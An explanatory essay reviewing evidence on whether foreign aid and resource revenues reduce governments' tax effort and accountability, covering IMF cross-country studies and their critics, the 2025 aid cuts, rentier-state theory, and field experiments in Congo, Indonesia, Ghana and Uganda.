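# Foreign aid, tax effort and the "intelligence curse" argument about AI revenues

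## Why outside money might replace taxes

Governments pay for what they do mainly by taxing their own people, but some also have outside money, such as foreign aid or revenue from oil sold abroad. Economists have asked since at least the 1960s whether a government with outside money taxes its people less (the *tax link*). Political scientists also ask whether a government that taxes its people less is less accountable to them (the *accountability link*). Accountability here means citizens' ability to make a government explain itself and to reward or punish it. Either link could hold without the other, so evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. A finance ministry might let tax collection slide when aid arrives, while voters still throw out ministers they dislike. Or a government might tax as hard as ever but stop listening to its citizens because donors now cover half the budget.

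### Grants, loans and tax effort

A grant is aid that the receiving government does not have to repay. A concessional loan must be repaid, but on terms much easier than the market's, usually at low interest and over many years. Part of such a loan is, in effect, a gift. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* calls this part the "grant element" and defines it as the loan's face value minus what the borrower's future payments are worth today, expressed as a percentage of the face value. A loan of $100 million whose future payments are worth $55 million today has a grant element of 45 percent. According to the UK government's *Grant Equivalent Technical Note*, 45 percent is also the minimum at which a loan from one government to another in the poorest group of countries counts as official aid.

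The tax base is everything a government could tax: incomes, sales, profits and property. Tax effort is how much the government collects compared with what that base would allow. *Countries' Tax Effort* (Fenochietto, Pessino and Fenochietto, 2026) estimates the most that each of 123 countries could feasibly raise, based on factors such as income per head, inequality and the make-up of the economy, and divides actual revenue by that maximum. A country with a tax effort of 0.60 leaves 40 percent of its possible revenue uncollected.

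Suppose a country could raise $20 billion a year and raises $15 billion. Its tax effort is 0.75. Now let revenue fall to $12 billion in two different ways:

- The government hands out exemptions and stops chasing late payers. The economy has not changed, so the country could still raise $20 billion, and effort drops to 0.60.
- A large mine closes and its workers go back to growing their own food. The country could now raise only $16 billion. Effort is 12 divided by 16, which is still 0.75.

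The treasury has lost $3 billion either way, but only the exemptions and the lax collection are changes in how the government taxes its existing base. Studies of aid and taxation therefore try to hold constant income per head, the size of farming and industry, and trade, and then look at whether aid goes with lower collection. Economists use the term "crowding out" for a fall in domestic revenue caused by aid or other outside money.

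The ceiling can only be estimated, and the estimates are shaky. Fenochietto and colleagues ran four statistical models on the same countries and got an average effort of 0.74 from one and around 0.60 from the other three. A World Bank paper by Le, Moreno-Dodson and Bayraktar defines capacity as the tax share predicted from a country's characteristics rather than a maximum, so a country can score above 1. Low effort can also be a policy choice rather than a failing. Singapore and South Korea score low for such rich countries, which Fenochietto and colleagues attribute largely to their governments choosing low tax rates. Mali and Zambia, by contrast, are poor and collect close to what they can.

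### What can happen when aid rises

Every government budget obeys an accounting identity:

taxes + aid + borrowing = spending

Here aid covers both grants and concessional loans, borrowing covers everything else the government borrows, and taxes include smaller items such as fees. *Fiscal Effects of Aid* (McGillivray and Morrissey, 2001) gives a longer version that splits spending into several kinds and adds debt service, but the short version is enough to show that if aid rises by 1 percent of GDP, another part of the budget must change too. According to the paper, aid to low-income countries in the mid- to late 1990s was about as large as their tax revenue and paid for roughly half of public spending.

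A hypothetical government taxes 15 percent of GDP, receives 5 percent in aid, borrows 3 percent and spends 23 percent. Its aid then rises to 6 percent.

| What the government does | Taxes | Aid | Borrowing | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 15 | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| Cuts taxes by the full amount | 14 | 6 | 3 | 23 |
| Spends the full amount | 15 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Borrows less | 15 | 6 | 2 | 23 |
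| Raises taxes to match donors' projects | 15.5 | 6 | 3 | 24.5 |
| Does a little of several things | 14.7 | 6 | 2.8 | 23.5 |

Only the tax cut is full crowding out, and even that need not be harmful. Clements, Gupta and colleagues (2004), in *Foreign Aid*, point out that a government may use lower taxes to pass the benefit of aid on to private business, which could help growth. But the tax column would also show 14 if well-connected firms saw the aid arrive and pressed for and won exemptions, so the figure can't distinguish a general rate cut from favors to a few firms.

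In the row where taxes rise, a donor pays for a project such as a road on condition that the government puts in money of its own. The donor's extra 1 percent requires a local contribution of 0.5 percent, which the government raises in tax because it does not want to borrow more. This happens only if the condition makes the government spend money it would not otherwise have spent. If it would have built the road anyway, it can let the donor pay and move its own money elsewhere (economists call such aid "fungible"), so it has no new spending to cover with taxes.

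Studies of real cases match quite different rows. In a study reviewed by McGillivray and Morrissey, Pack and Pack found that each extra dollar of aid to Indonesia was associated with 29 cents more domestic revenue and $1.37 more spending. In their later study of the Dominican Republic, each extra dollar was associated with 39 cents less revenue and 27 cents less spending, which by the identity implies that most of the dollar went to reducing the deficit or paying debts. McGillivray and Morrissey warn that findings in this field vary considerably with the method, so these figures are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

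The identity also does not show why aid or taxes changed. If a drought ruins the harvest, farmers and traders pay less tax, and donors send help because of the drought. The accounts then show aid up and taxes down, exactly as in the crowding-out row, although the aid did not affect taxes. Because low revenue may attract aid, a link between the two does not show that aid lowered revenue. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and it is a concern in nearly every study of the link between aid and taxes.

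### Why a government might prefer aid to taxes

The classic reason for treating loans and grants separately is that loans must be repaid. A government that borrows today will need revenue to repay the debt, so a forward-looking finance minister keeps taxes up and spends the money with some care, whereas a grant can replace taxes. Clements and colleagues concede that the strength of this argument depends on what ministers expect, since a loan starts to look like a grant if the terms are very soft and donors often forgive the debt. A minister who will be out of office before the first repayment has even less reason to worry about it. Their study of 107 countries found the expected difference between loans and grants, with lower revenue offsetting 28 cents of each extra grant dollar in the main estimate, though later researchers have disputed that result.

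Another reason is political, and it applies to any money that a government does not have to collect from its own people. Mascagni (2016), in *Aid and Taxation in Ethiopia*, describes tax revenue as something a government has to earn by bargaining with citizens and giving them services in return. Aid requires no such exchange with citizens, so it can be politically easier for leaders to rely on.

Taxes can be politically hard to impose. The economist Nicholas Kaldor gives an example from Turkey in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in an authorized Spanish reprint as *¿Aprenderán a gravar los países subdesarrollados?* (roughly, "Will underdeveloped countries learn to tax?"; Kaldor, 1963). Turkey's planning organization had proposed a land tax that spared the smallest farms and took a rising share from the largest. It would have raised enough to pay for the new five-year development plan.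 The cabinet approved the plan but rejected the tax, and the organization's senior officials reportedly all resigned in protest.

Kaldor thought this sort of refusal was the main reason poor countries collected so little tax. They typically collected 8 to 15 percent of their national product at the time, while rich countries collected 25 to 30 percent. He gave less weight to the usual explanation, that poor people have nothing to spare. He had found plenty to tax in Chile, where property owners' personal consumption alone came to more than 20 percent of national product, probably three times the share in the United States. By his rough estimate, a typical poor country collected at most a fifth, and perhaps only a tenth, of the direct taxes due on incomes other than wages and salaries. In today's terms, he thought the problem was low tax effort much more than a small tax base.

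Kaldor believed that rich countries had a duty to help, but he expected their aid to be fruitful only as "a complement to domestic effort" and not as a substitute for it. Students of aid still cite this warning. If the obstacle to taxing landowners is political, outside money lets a cabinet put off taxing them for another year. This is the simplest version of the argument that aid can replace taxes, and Kaldor offered it as a judgment without testing it.

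Unlike oil revenue, aid comes from donors who attach conditions and want a say in policy, which Mascagni counts as a real political burden on the receiving government. Some of the conditions concern taxes. Donors also pay for advisers, training and computer systems in tax offices, and a reforming minister can cite their backing to deflect blame for an unpopular change. All of this pushes tax revenue up, so theory alone cannot settle whether aid raises or lowers it overall.

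### Rentier states and the tax bargain

In economics, rent is the income from controlling a scarce resource, minus the cost of bringing it into use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 in total to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the idea its modern form in a 1970 study of Iran, applying the term to countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad.

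*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) follows Mahdavy in requiring that a rentier state's rent come from abroad. A landlord's rent inside a country is paid out of what others there produce, so the state still depends on a productive domestic economy, whereas rent from abroad can support a state that has hardly any. Beblawi adds that few people take part in producing the rent and that the government is its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fit this description closely, with oil providing more than 90 percent of budget revenue and employing 2 or 3 percent of the workforce. Beblawi argues that because citizens paid almost no taxes, they demanded far less say in politics.

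He counts some aid as rent too. Superpowers paid Egypt, Syria and even remote Somalia for their position on the map, much as an oil company pays for a well. (Food aid after a drought is a poor fit for the word, since the receiving government controls nothing scarce. It is still money that no taxpayer at home handed over.)

Beblawi describes the Gulf states but does not compare them with similar states that did tax, and his own material suggests another explanation for why their citizens demanded little. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families, at prices largely unrelated to market value, to tie them to the new state. Those families had a reason to be loyal whether or not the state taxed them. Oil money can also pay for repression. The Policy Center for the New South's *Africa and the New Rentier Effect* (2019) reports the view that officials in rentier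 states use unearned income to suppress calls for democracy. If favors or repression keep citizens from making demands, then outside money weakens accountability by a route other than taxation, and restoring taxes would not necessarily restore accountability.

The accountability link draws on an older idea about Europe, that rulers who needed taxes had to bargain with the people who paid them. In the best-known version, by the historian Charles Tilly, wars became more expensive, kings pressed their taxpayers harder, and the taxpayers resisted. In England, the settlement gave them representation and legal protection. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, formally modeled this bargain for a government in need of revenue. In their model, particular groups can gain control over policy, and their influence depends partly on how easily they can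 use the market to escape the tax. A merchant who can ship his goods to another port has much more bargaining power than a peasant who can't move his field. So even in theory the tax bargain does not give everybody a voice, and Bates and Lien present their model as an account of democracy's limits as well as its origins.

Boucoyannis (2015) disputes this history in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*. She argues that representation arose where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation rather than a right that kings conceded because they needed money. If so, a weak government's need for money does little to explain why representation arose.

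Even if taxation did help to create parliaments, as Tilly argued, parliaments would not necessarily lose their power once the taxes went. Institutions can outlast the bargain that produced them, and a country that already has courts, parties and a free press when the outside money arrives is in a different position from Kuwait in 1950. It is also unclear how much tax would have to disappear. Beblawi was writing about states with practically no taxes. In the invented budget above, the government that simply spends its extra aid still taxes 15 percent of GDP, and the share of its spending that taxes cover falls from 65 to 62.5 percent.

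States with resource rents tend to tax lightly. *Building Tax Capacity for Growth and Development*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Baer, Bellon and colleagues (2025), looks at developing countries that collect less than 15 percent of GDP in tax. In the resource-rich ones, tax revenue has stayed at about 8 percent of GDP since the early 1990s, while in the others it has risen by around 2 percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that oil and mineral revenues replace taxes, but it doesn't prove it, because many of the resource-rich countries are also fragile or at war, which makes taxes hard to collect with or without resources.

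Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine revived the question in April 2025 in a set of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argued that states living on revenue from artificial intelligence (AI) would lose their reason to invest in their people, as some oil states have. If AI did most paid work better or more cheaply than humans, they reasoned, a government could get its income from the companies that run the AI and would no longer need to tax its citizens' wages.

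## Aid and tax collection: the IMF study and its critics

If aid replaces taxes, governments should collect less revenue when they receive more aid, other things being equal. In *Foreign Aid and Revenue Response*, Pivovarsky, Clements and colleagues (2003) looked for this pattern in 107 countries between 1970 and 2000. The four economists, three of them at the IMF, separated grants from loans, which most earlier researchers had not done, and used the standard controls for income, economic structure and trade.

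### The IMF estimates

The average country received grants worth 4 percent of GDP. Clements and colleagues estimated that doubling these grants, which adds another 4 percent of GDP, would reduce revenue by about 1.1 percent of GDP. Dividing 1.1 by 4 gives the 28 cents per grant dollar mentioned earlier, so the government still gains 72 cents from each additional dollar. Their other estimates convert to cents in the same way.

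| Aid that doubles | Added aid (points of GDP) | Change in revenue (points of GDP) | Change per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, main estimate | 4 | −1.1 | −28 cents |
| Grants, allowing for persistence | 4 | −0.4 | −10 cents |
| Grants, more corrupt half of countries | 4 | −1.3 | −33 cents |
| Grants, most corrupt quarter | 4 | −3.8 | −95 cents |
| Loans, main estimate | 1.5 | +0.35 | +23 cents |
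| Loans, allowing for persistence | 1.5 | +0.2 | +13 cents |

"Persistence" means that revenue changes slowly. A government that collects 15 percent of GDP this year will probably collect about 15 percent next year, whatever donors do, so thirty years of data from one country provide far fewer than thirty independent observations. When the IMF team accounted for persistence, the estimated loss on grants fell from 28 cents to 10 cents. The team kept 28 cents as its main result, but revenue plainly persists, so the 10-cent estimate deserves at least as much weight.

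Loans were associated with higher revenue either way, perhaps because ministers set taxes with repayment in mind. Lenders may also prefer governments that already collect taxes well.

The most alarming estimate is that lower revenue canceled 95 cents of each dollar of grants in the most corrupt quarter of countries, as ranked by a published corruption index. But that quarter contains at most 27 countries. It also makes up half of the "more corrupt half", where the loss is only 33 cents. For both figures to be right, grants would have to do roughly no harm to revenue in the next most corrupt quarter, or even raise it. There may be a threshold of corruption beyond which well-connected taxpayers capture everything, but such a large difference between neighboring groups could also come from a noisy estimate.

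The authors read their results calmly. They described the average effect as modest and thought that a general switch from loans to grants would not do much damage to tax collection. They explicitly rejected the conclusion that donors should limit aid to the most corrupt countries or give loans instead. Donors should rather help those countries to close exemptions and enforce the taxes they have, and might set a minimum level of domestic revenue and monitor it. They also listed work still to do, including further tests of causality and a separation of cash aid from aid in kind. (A shipment of grain does not pay a civil servant's salary, so it may affect taxes differently.)

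### Why a one-year lag may not be enough

Low revenue may attract aid, so causation could run from revenue to aid, a problem economists call endogeneity. The IMF team's simplest check was to compare revenue with aid from earlier years ("lagged" aid), because a failed harvest that reduces revenue this year can't have caused last year's aid. The results hardly changed, and they also stayed broadly similar after a more formal correction.

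Lagging the grants helps if donors are responding to sudden shortfalls, but not if some lasting feature of a country keeps its taxes low and its aid high. Suppose country A collects 10 percent of GDP in tax and receives 8 percent in grants every year because most of its people are poor farmers. Country B is richer, and every year it collects 20 percent and receives 2 percent. Grants have no effect on taxes in either country. A comparison of the two will still show more aid going with less tax, and using grants from last year or ten years ago won't change the result, because the figures are the same every year.

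Holding income and farming constant removes only part of this problem. Morrissey and Torrance (2015), in *Aid and Taxation*, give the example of a country that depends on a few export crops or minerals. Such a country may run trade deficits that attract aid, and its government may be reluctant to tax the few exporters who could drive growth.

Researchers can also compare each country only with its own past. This removes permanent differences, such as those between A and B, but not the effects of slow changes within a country. As a country grows over thirty years, its tax base expands and donors gradually withdraw, so taxes rise as aid falls even if neither affects the other.

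Another approach uses an instrument, something that shifts aid without otherwise affecting taxes. Some economists have used recipients' geographical distance from donors, together with cultural and colonial ties, and have still found that grants lower tax collection. This is probably the best evidence for the IMF team's finding, but the ties are a questionable instrument because a former colony may both receive more aid from its old ruler and have inherited that ruler's tax offices.

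The conditions that donors attach to aid also complicate its relationship with taxes. Lenders have often asked governments to liberalize trade, and Morrissey and Torrance point out that such reforms usually reduce tariff revenue, at least for a while. Tax revenue then falls as aid rises, even though tax collectors are working as hard as before. This is arguably an effect of aid, but Kaldor feared a different one, that ministers would stop taxing because they no longer needed the money.

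### Attempts to repeat the result

If aid weakens tax effort, it may take years to do so, because tax offices and enforcement habits change slowly. Clist and Morrissey (2011), in *Aid and tax revenue*, therefore tested for delayed effects, using data on 82 developing countries from 1970 to 2005. They found a negative relationship between aid and tax within the same year, but no robust negative effect in the years after the aid was given. The negative relationship also disappeared when they looked only at 1985–2005. If grants had any significant effect after the mid-1980s, it was to raise revenue.

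The change in the 1980s may not be real. Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid And Domestic Taxation*, did not find it in other data and suspected it came from joining pre-1990 figures to newer ones that were not comparable.

Carter (2013), in *Does Foreign Aid Displace Domestic Taxation?*, objected that many of the statistical methods rest on restrictive assumptions, for example that an extra dollar of aid has the same effect in every country. Using methods that let the effect differ between countries, or let groups of countries follow their own paths over time, Carter found little evidence that aid displaces taxes. According to Clist, Carter also showed that the IMF result was sensitive to the choice of countries and years, and suggested that endogeneity might be producing it.

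Sanjeev Gupta, one of the IMF study's four authors, returned to the question with new colleagues in *Foreign Aid and Revenue* (Benedek, Crivelli and colleagues, 2014), which covered 118 countries from 1980 to 2009. They again found that revenue was lower where grants were higher, and found no such link for loans. But the link between aid and revenue had weakened, and they attributed this to many governments' greater efforts to collect tax.

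The IMF study's basic estimate is small. In the version that Clist reprints, an extra percentage point of GDP in grants is associated with about 0.6 percent less tax revenue. For a government that collects 15 percent of GDP in tax, that is 0.09 percentage points of GDP, or 9 cents less tax per dollar of grants. If grants had no effect, a link this strong would appear by chance slightly less than one time in ten, and most economists would want stronger evidence than that.

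The 2012 working-paper version of *Foreign Aid and Revenue* breaks the result down by type of tax. Where grants were higher, governments collected less value-added, excise and income tax, but more trade tax. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors' demands for lower tariffs explain the negative link between grants and revenue, since those demands should have reduced trade taxes.

Clist could not reproduce these estimates using the revenue data that Benedek and colleagues gave him and the other sources they listed. The revenue data had no figures for six countries in their published list. Trade averaged about 19 percent of GDP in their paper and 54 percent in the data he rebuilt. In his closest reconstruction, with 99 countries, the estimated effect of aid was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

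He blamed the revenue data, which Benedek and colleagues had combined from seven series with different definitions. When a country's figures came from the same series in consecutive years, revenue changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points of GDP. In the 96 cases where the series switched, the average change was 4.9 points, most of it presumably caused by the switch. A statistical method that relies on year-to-year changes would count those jumps as real tax increases and cuts.

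The largest of the seven series has a different flaw. It counts grants as government revenue, so measured revenue rises automatically whenever grants do. This should have hidden crowding out rather than made it appear. The flaw also undermines Clist's own positive result. He analyzed five series separately and found that grants significantly raised revenue in two of them, including this one. He then combined two series in a single model and found a stronger positive effect, but this series was again one of the two.

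Clist's cleanest test used a new dataset with consistent definitions, built by the International Centre for Tax and Development, a research network. Higher grants were associated with slightly lower taxes in the same year and no detectable change one or two years later. Clist concluded in his 2016 article, *Foreign aid and domestic taxation*, that the evidence pointed to "a modest but positive effect" of aid, but "no clear effect" would better describe the result of this test.

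Morrissey and Torrance used the same dataset for 89 countries between 1980 and 2010 to test how robust the results were. In the simplest model, with no lag, higher total aid was associated with lower taxes. Grants alone were not, and with lags of five or ten years, higher grants were associated with higher taxes. When they added inflation, corruption and oil production to the model without a lag, aid had no significant effect in any form. They warn that the positive results are no more robust than the negative ones, and conclude that countries and donors differ too much for a single average to be meaningful.

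They also checked the IMF team's finding about corrupt countries and found limited support for it. Among countries with weak institutions, grants were associated with lower taxes five years later but not ten years later. Morrissey and Torrance thought this might only reflect that such countries tend to be poor, tax little and receive large grants. Nobody in this exchange has reproduced a loss close to 95 cents on independent data, though a smaller loss in badly governed countries remains possible.

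These papers come from a small group of researchers. Gupta worked on both of the IMF papers that found crowding out, and Clist and Morrissey wrote or co-wrote most of the rebuttals, so counting the papers on each side is a poor way to judge which is right. Later cross-country studies have not settled the question, and economists still publish positive, negative and null results.

### Ethiopia and Pakistan

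Single-country studies avoid comparing countries as different as Mali and Mauritius, but they usually have only a few decades of annual figures, so one war or reform can dominate the data.

Giulia Mascagni's research on Ethiopia found that aid was associated with higher tax revenue. *Fiscal Response to Foreign Aid in an Aid-Recipient Economy* reports the opposite for Pakistan between 1972 and 2016, when both grants and loans tended to displace taxes. The Pakistani result fits Kaldor's warning but not the idea that having to repay loans protects tax revenue, unless ministers expected donors to forgive the loans.

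If both results are right, the average effect across countries could be close to zero even though aid changed tax collection a good deal in each of them. This is a reason not to read the null results as proof that aid never matters. Why two governments would respond so differently is still unclear, and there are too many possible explanations to choose between them with only two countries.

### The aid cuts of 2025

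Governments that relax tax collection when aid arrives might tighten it when aid is cut. Major donor governments cut aid by more than 23 percent in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record, and *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia 2026) cites a projected further drop of 6.9 percent in 2026. *Aid Is Falling Fast. What Can African Countries Do?* (Aoyagi 2026) gives early estimates that aid from individual donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 26 percent in 2025. Donors made these cuts for their own reasons and not because of changes in the recipients' economies, which makes the cuts close to ideal for a researcher worried about endogeneity.

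So far, few governments have responded to aid cuts by raising taxes. *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* (February 2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reviews the budget documents of 18 African countries that had relied heavily on US aid. The United States had paused its programs in January 2025 and canceled most contracts in March, and these countries usually present their budgets in June, so ministers had some time to react. The paper reports that 12 of the 18 governments acknowledged the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only two proposed to raise more revenue in response. Tanzania raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gambling, and rail and air tickets. Sierra Leone promised a broader tax base without naming any measures.

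The IMF surveyed 28 African governments and found a wider mix of responses. Aoyagi reports that some were stepping up revenue collection, but others let programs lapse, cut public investment or borrowed more.

This is only weak evidence against crowding out. Aid to the region averaged 3 percent of GDP in 2024. If all of it had fallen by 26 percent, the loss would be about 0.8 percentage points of GDP. On the IMF study's main estimate, governments would make up 28 cents of each lost dollar, or 0.2 points of GDP. On the 10-cent estimate, they would make up less than 0.1 points. Revenue in Clist's data moved by 1.3 points in an ordinary year, so a response this small would be very hard to see even if the IMF study were exactly right.

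Much of the lost money also never passed through a treasury. Charities and donors' own staff often ran clinics and food programs directly. When such a program closes, patients lose a service, but the finance ministry loses no money and has no immediate reason to raise taxes. The US aid agency had also backed tax modernization in Africa, according to another analysis from the Center for Global Development. Cutting aid that supports tax collection could lower revenue.

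A minister can relax enforcement within a single budget year, but hiring auditors and repealing exemptions take much longer. Forecasts can't replace waiting for the actual revenue results. The think tank's *Revenue Optimism Won't Replace Lost Aid in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) compares the revenue gains that IMF staff project for 2025–30 with what the same countries achieved before the pandemic, and argues that many of the projections are unrealistic.

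*Developing Countries Feel Squeeze From Lower Natural Resource Revenue, Falling Foreign Aid* (2026), an IMF analysis, finds that developing countries' budget grants and nontax income from natural resources have fallen by a combined 3.8 percent of GDP since 2000, while tax revenue has risen by 2.6 percent of GDP. If the whole tax increase were a response to these losses, governments would have replaced 68 cents of every dollar lost, far more than even the IMF study's main estimate implies. But economic growth and better tax administration probably account for much of the increase, and would have raised tax revenue whatever happened to aid.

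### How large the effect could be

On this evidence, the average loss in tax collection is unlikely to be much more than a quarter of each grant dollar. When the IMF team allows for persistence, its estimate falls to a tenth. The basic estimate from Benedek and colleagues is about the same, and tests on the most consistent data show no reliable effect in either direction. The typical effect of grants on tax collection is probably between a small loss and a small gain. The case for a large loss is strongest in very corrupt countries, but even there it depends heavily on one estimate from about two dozen such countries.

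So aid does not generally lead governments to stop taxing, though it may in some places. That doesn't settle whether aid makes them less accountable. As Clist observes, aid could raise tax revenue and still leave taxes paying for a smaller share of government spending.

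## Do governments answer less to people they do not tax?

The idea that taxes make governments accountable has two versions. In one, people demand more say whenever they pay more tax. In the other, they demand it only when they pay a lot and get little back. The political scientist Michael Ross tested both across countries in 2004 and found support only for the second, as Morrison reports in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009). High taxes relative to government services were associated with moves toward democracy, but high taxes alone were not.

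If Ross was right, aid could weaken accountability without lowering taxes. In the invented budget from earlier, the government that spends all its extra aid still taxes 15 percent of GDP, but its spending rises from 23 to 24 percent. Citizens get slightly more for the same taxes, so they have slightly less reason to demand a say in government.

### Outside money and the survival of regimes

Morrison grouped aid, borrowing and the income of state-owned companies, including oil companies, as money a government can spend without taxing anyone. On average, this money covered 27 percent of government spending. Using data on 104 countries from 1973 to 2001, he found that countries with more of it per person were less likely to shift sharply toward or away from democracy. He found the same stabilizing effect when he looked separately at aid, state-company income and the remainder, much of which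 was borrowing.

When non-tax revenue fell from the 75th percentile to the median, the estimated chance of a regime shift rose by 30 percent in a dictatorship and by 125 percent in a democracy. Shifts occurred in only about 5 percent of yearly observations, so even with the larger increase, most regimes would survive in a given year.

A stable government can still be accountable. A democracy that survives still holds elections, and a dictator who spends money to prevent a revolt is responding to his people, even if they can't vote him out. Morrison argues that non-tax revenue lets a dictator spend more on poor citizens who might otherwise revolt, and lets a democracy tax the rich less, so that they have less reason to back a coup. His data fit both ideas. Dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spent more per person on health, education, housing and welfare, though for state-company income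 alone the lasting effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The direction of causation is uncertain here too. Donors and lenders may pull out of a country because they expect its government to fall. Morrison used the previous year's revenue and controlled for past upheavals, but he concedes that expectations might play some part.

Researchers disagree more sharply about oil alone. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on resources did not promote dictatorship. Skeptics also suspect that bad government leads to more oil production, rather than the reverse. Ross (2015) replied in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that bad government reduces oil production because companies avoid risky countries. Rich democracies had about ten times as much foreign mining investment per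 square kilometer as developing countries. If Ross is right, the bias should hide a link between oil and dictatorship rather than create a false one.

Ross also cites a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He is defending a view he helped establish, but his reply to the reverse-causation argument is good. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is fairly strong, though Ross thinks the effect emerged only after the 1970s. He reports mixed results for democracies.

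None of these comparisons separates the effect of low taxes from the effects of the favors and repression that oil money can also fund. Experiments can get closer, because researchers can change what people pay in taxes, or what they hear about public money, while barely changing the government's budget.

### A tax campaign in Congo

In 2015 the Democratic Republic of Congo divided its provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost diamond-rich territory. Its finance minister said revenue fell by 40 percent. The governor turned to a property tax that almost no household had ever paid. This is one case of a government trying to collect more tax after losing resource money, and it also led to an unusually good experiment.

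In 2016, the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. They went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a taxpayer number on the house and asked for the tax. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for the median household. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) compares 356 neighborhoods with and without these visits. The visits raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

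The government also held town hall meetings and invited residents to leave anonymous evaluations of its work in a box downtown. People in the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or submit an evaluation, an increase of 31 percent. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in travel costs and time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

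Weigel thinks residents were mostly bargaining. About a third of the comments at the meetings asked for better government in return for taxes. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel also points out that 86 percent of participants in the taxed neighborhoods had not paid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 88 percent of all owners there had not paid either.

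His better evidence is that households the collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than those they had missed, while registered owners who paid were no more likely to take part than those who did not. So the demand for tax seems to have mattered more than the payment. But people who had already paid could no longer bargain by withholding that year's tax, and Weigel concedes that bargaining alone doesn't explain why they came. Some residents may have come because the campaign persuaded them that the government was more capable than they had thought.

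### Experiments with the source of money

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested a much milder treatment on 1,863 adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. One group earned 14,000 rupiah, of which the canvasser took back 4,000 as a simulated tax. The other group earned 10,000 rupiah and paid no tax, so both groups kept the same amount, about a dollar. The canvasser told the first group about the taxes in the district's budget and the second about its oil revenue and transfers from the central government.

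In *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, the dissertation behind the article, Paler (2012) reports that the simulated tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points. With the tax, use of a postcard to tell the government to do a better job rose by 6 points. The tax did not increase the total number of people who returned a postcard, which required a ten-minute walk on average.

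Some people in each group also learned how the district spent its money, including that only about 30 percent went to programs and services for citizens. This information raised the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. The increase was 44 percentage points, and it was about the same whether or not people had paid the simulated tax. That is encouraging for countries that depend on oil or aid, because it suggests that people can care about waste without having paid for it. Some economists think outside money harms accountability mainly because voters can't see how much of it there is. If they are right, publishing the budget might help more than raising taxes.

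In Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and two colleagues ran identical experiments on representative samples of citizens and found that people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes (*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, 2019). An earlier version by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, *Taxation without representation* (2017), reports that roughly half of the participants signed petitions and donated money to have public funds scrutinized. They were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or aid, even among people who paid taxes. The researchers suggest that value-added taxes are hard to notice because they are part of the price of goods, and that people may feel they own all public money wherever it comes from.

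### Why the results differ

| Place | What citizens experienced | Could they refuse to pay? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kananga, Congo | A collector registered them and asked for tax | Yes, and most did not pay | 5 points more took part |
| Blora, Indonesia | A canvasser took part of their earnings as a simulated tax | No | 5 points more wanted to monitor the budget, but no more returned postcards |
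| Ghana and Uganda | Researchers varied whether the money came from taxes, oil or aid | There was nothing to refuse | About half acted, whatever the source |

In Kananga, residents faced a new and real demand for money, and they could withhold payment until the government offered something. Participants in Blora felt a small loss and heard that taxes made up part of the budget, but they had nothing to bargain with. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda changed only what people were thinking about. Kananga shows the largest effect on costly participation, as we would expect if the power to withhold payment drives people to act.

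This is a plausible reading, but Kananga and Blora also differ in other ways. Most people in Kananga had never dealt with a tax collector. In Blora, 93 percent of participants said their household had paid some tax in the past year, so even those who heard about oil money were mostly taxpayers. A few minutes with a canvasser is a weak test of what would happen to people who had lived without taxes for decades.

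The experiments also add taxes or draw attention to them, while the argument about rentier states concerns people whose government does not need their taxes. People who become more active when a collector first arrives won't necessarily become less active when he stops coming, because they may have formed habits or organizations by then. ICTD, the research network whose revenue data Clist used, points out that we can't tell from the Kananga campaign whether the extra participation would fade as people got used to paying.

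### Limits on rulers

Outside money probably does less harm where a parliament and courts already restrain the ruler. In *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, Masi, Savoia and Sen (2020) tested part of this idea on 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. They separated farmland and forests from oil, gas, coal and minerals, which come from a few places that a small elite can control. They measured a government's capacity to tax by the share of its non-resource tax revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and capital gains, because those taxes take more administrative skill to collect.

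They rated limits on the executive from 0 to 6. At a rating of 0, when the share of national wealth made up of oil and other concentrated resources rose by 1 percentage point, the share of taxes from income and profits fell by about 0.6 points. At 1 it fell by about 0.5 points, and from 2 upward they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Farmland and forests had no clear effect at any rating. The pattern was similar when they instead measured total non-resource taxes as a share of GDP, and when they left out the biggest commodity producers.

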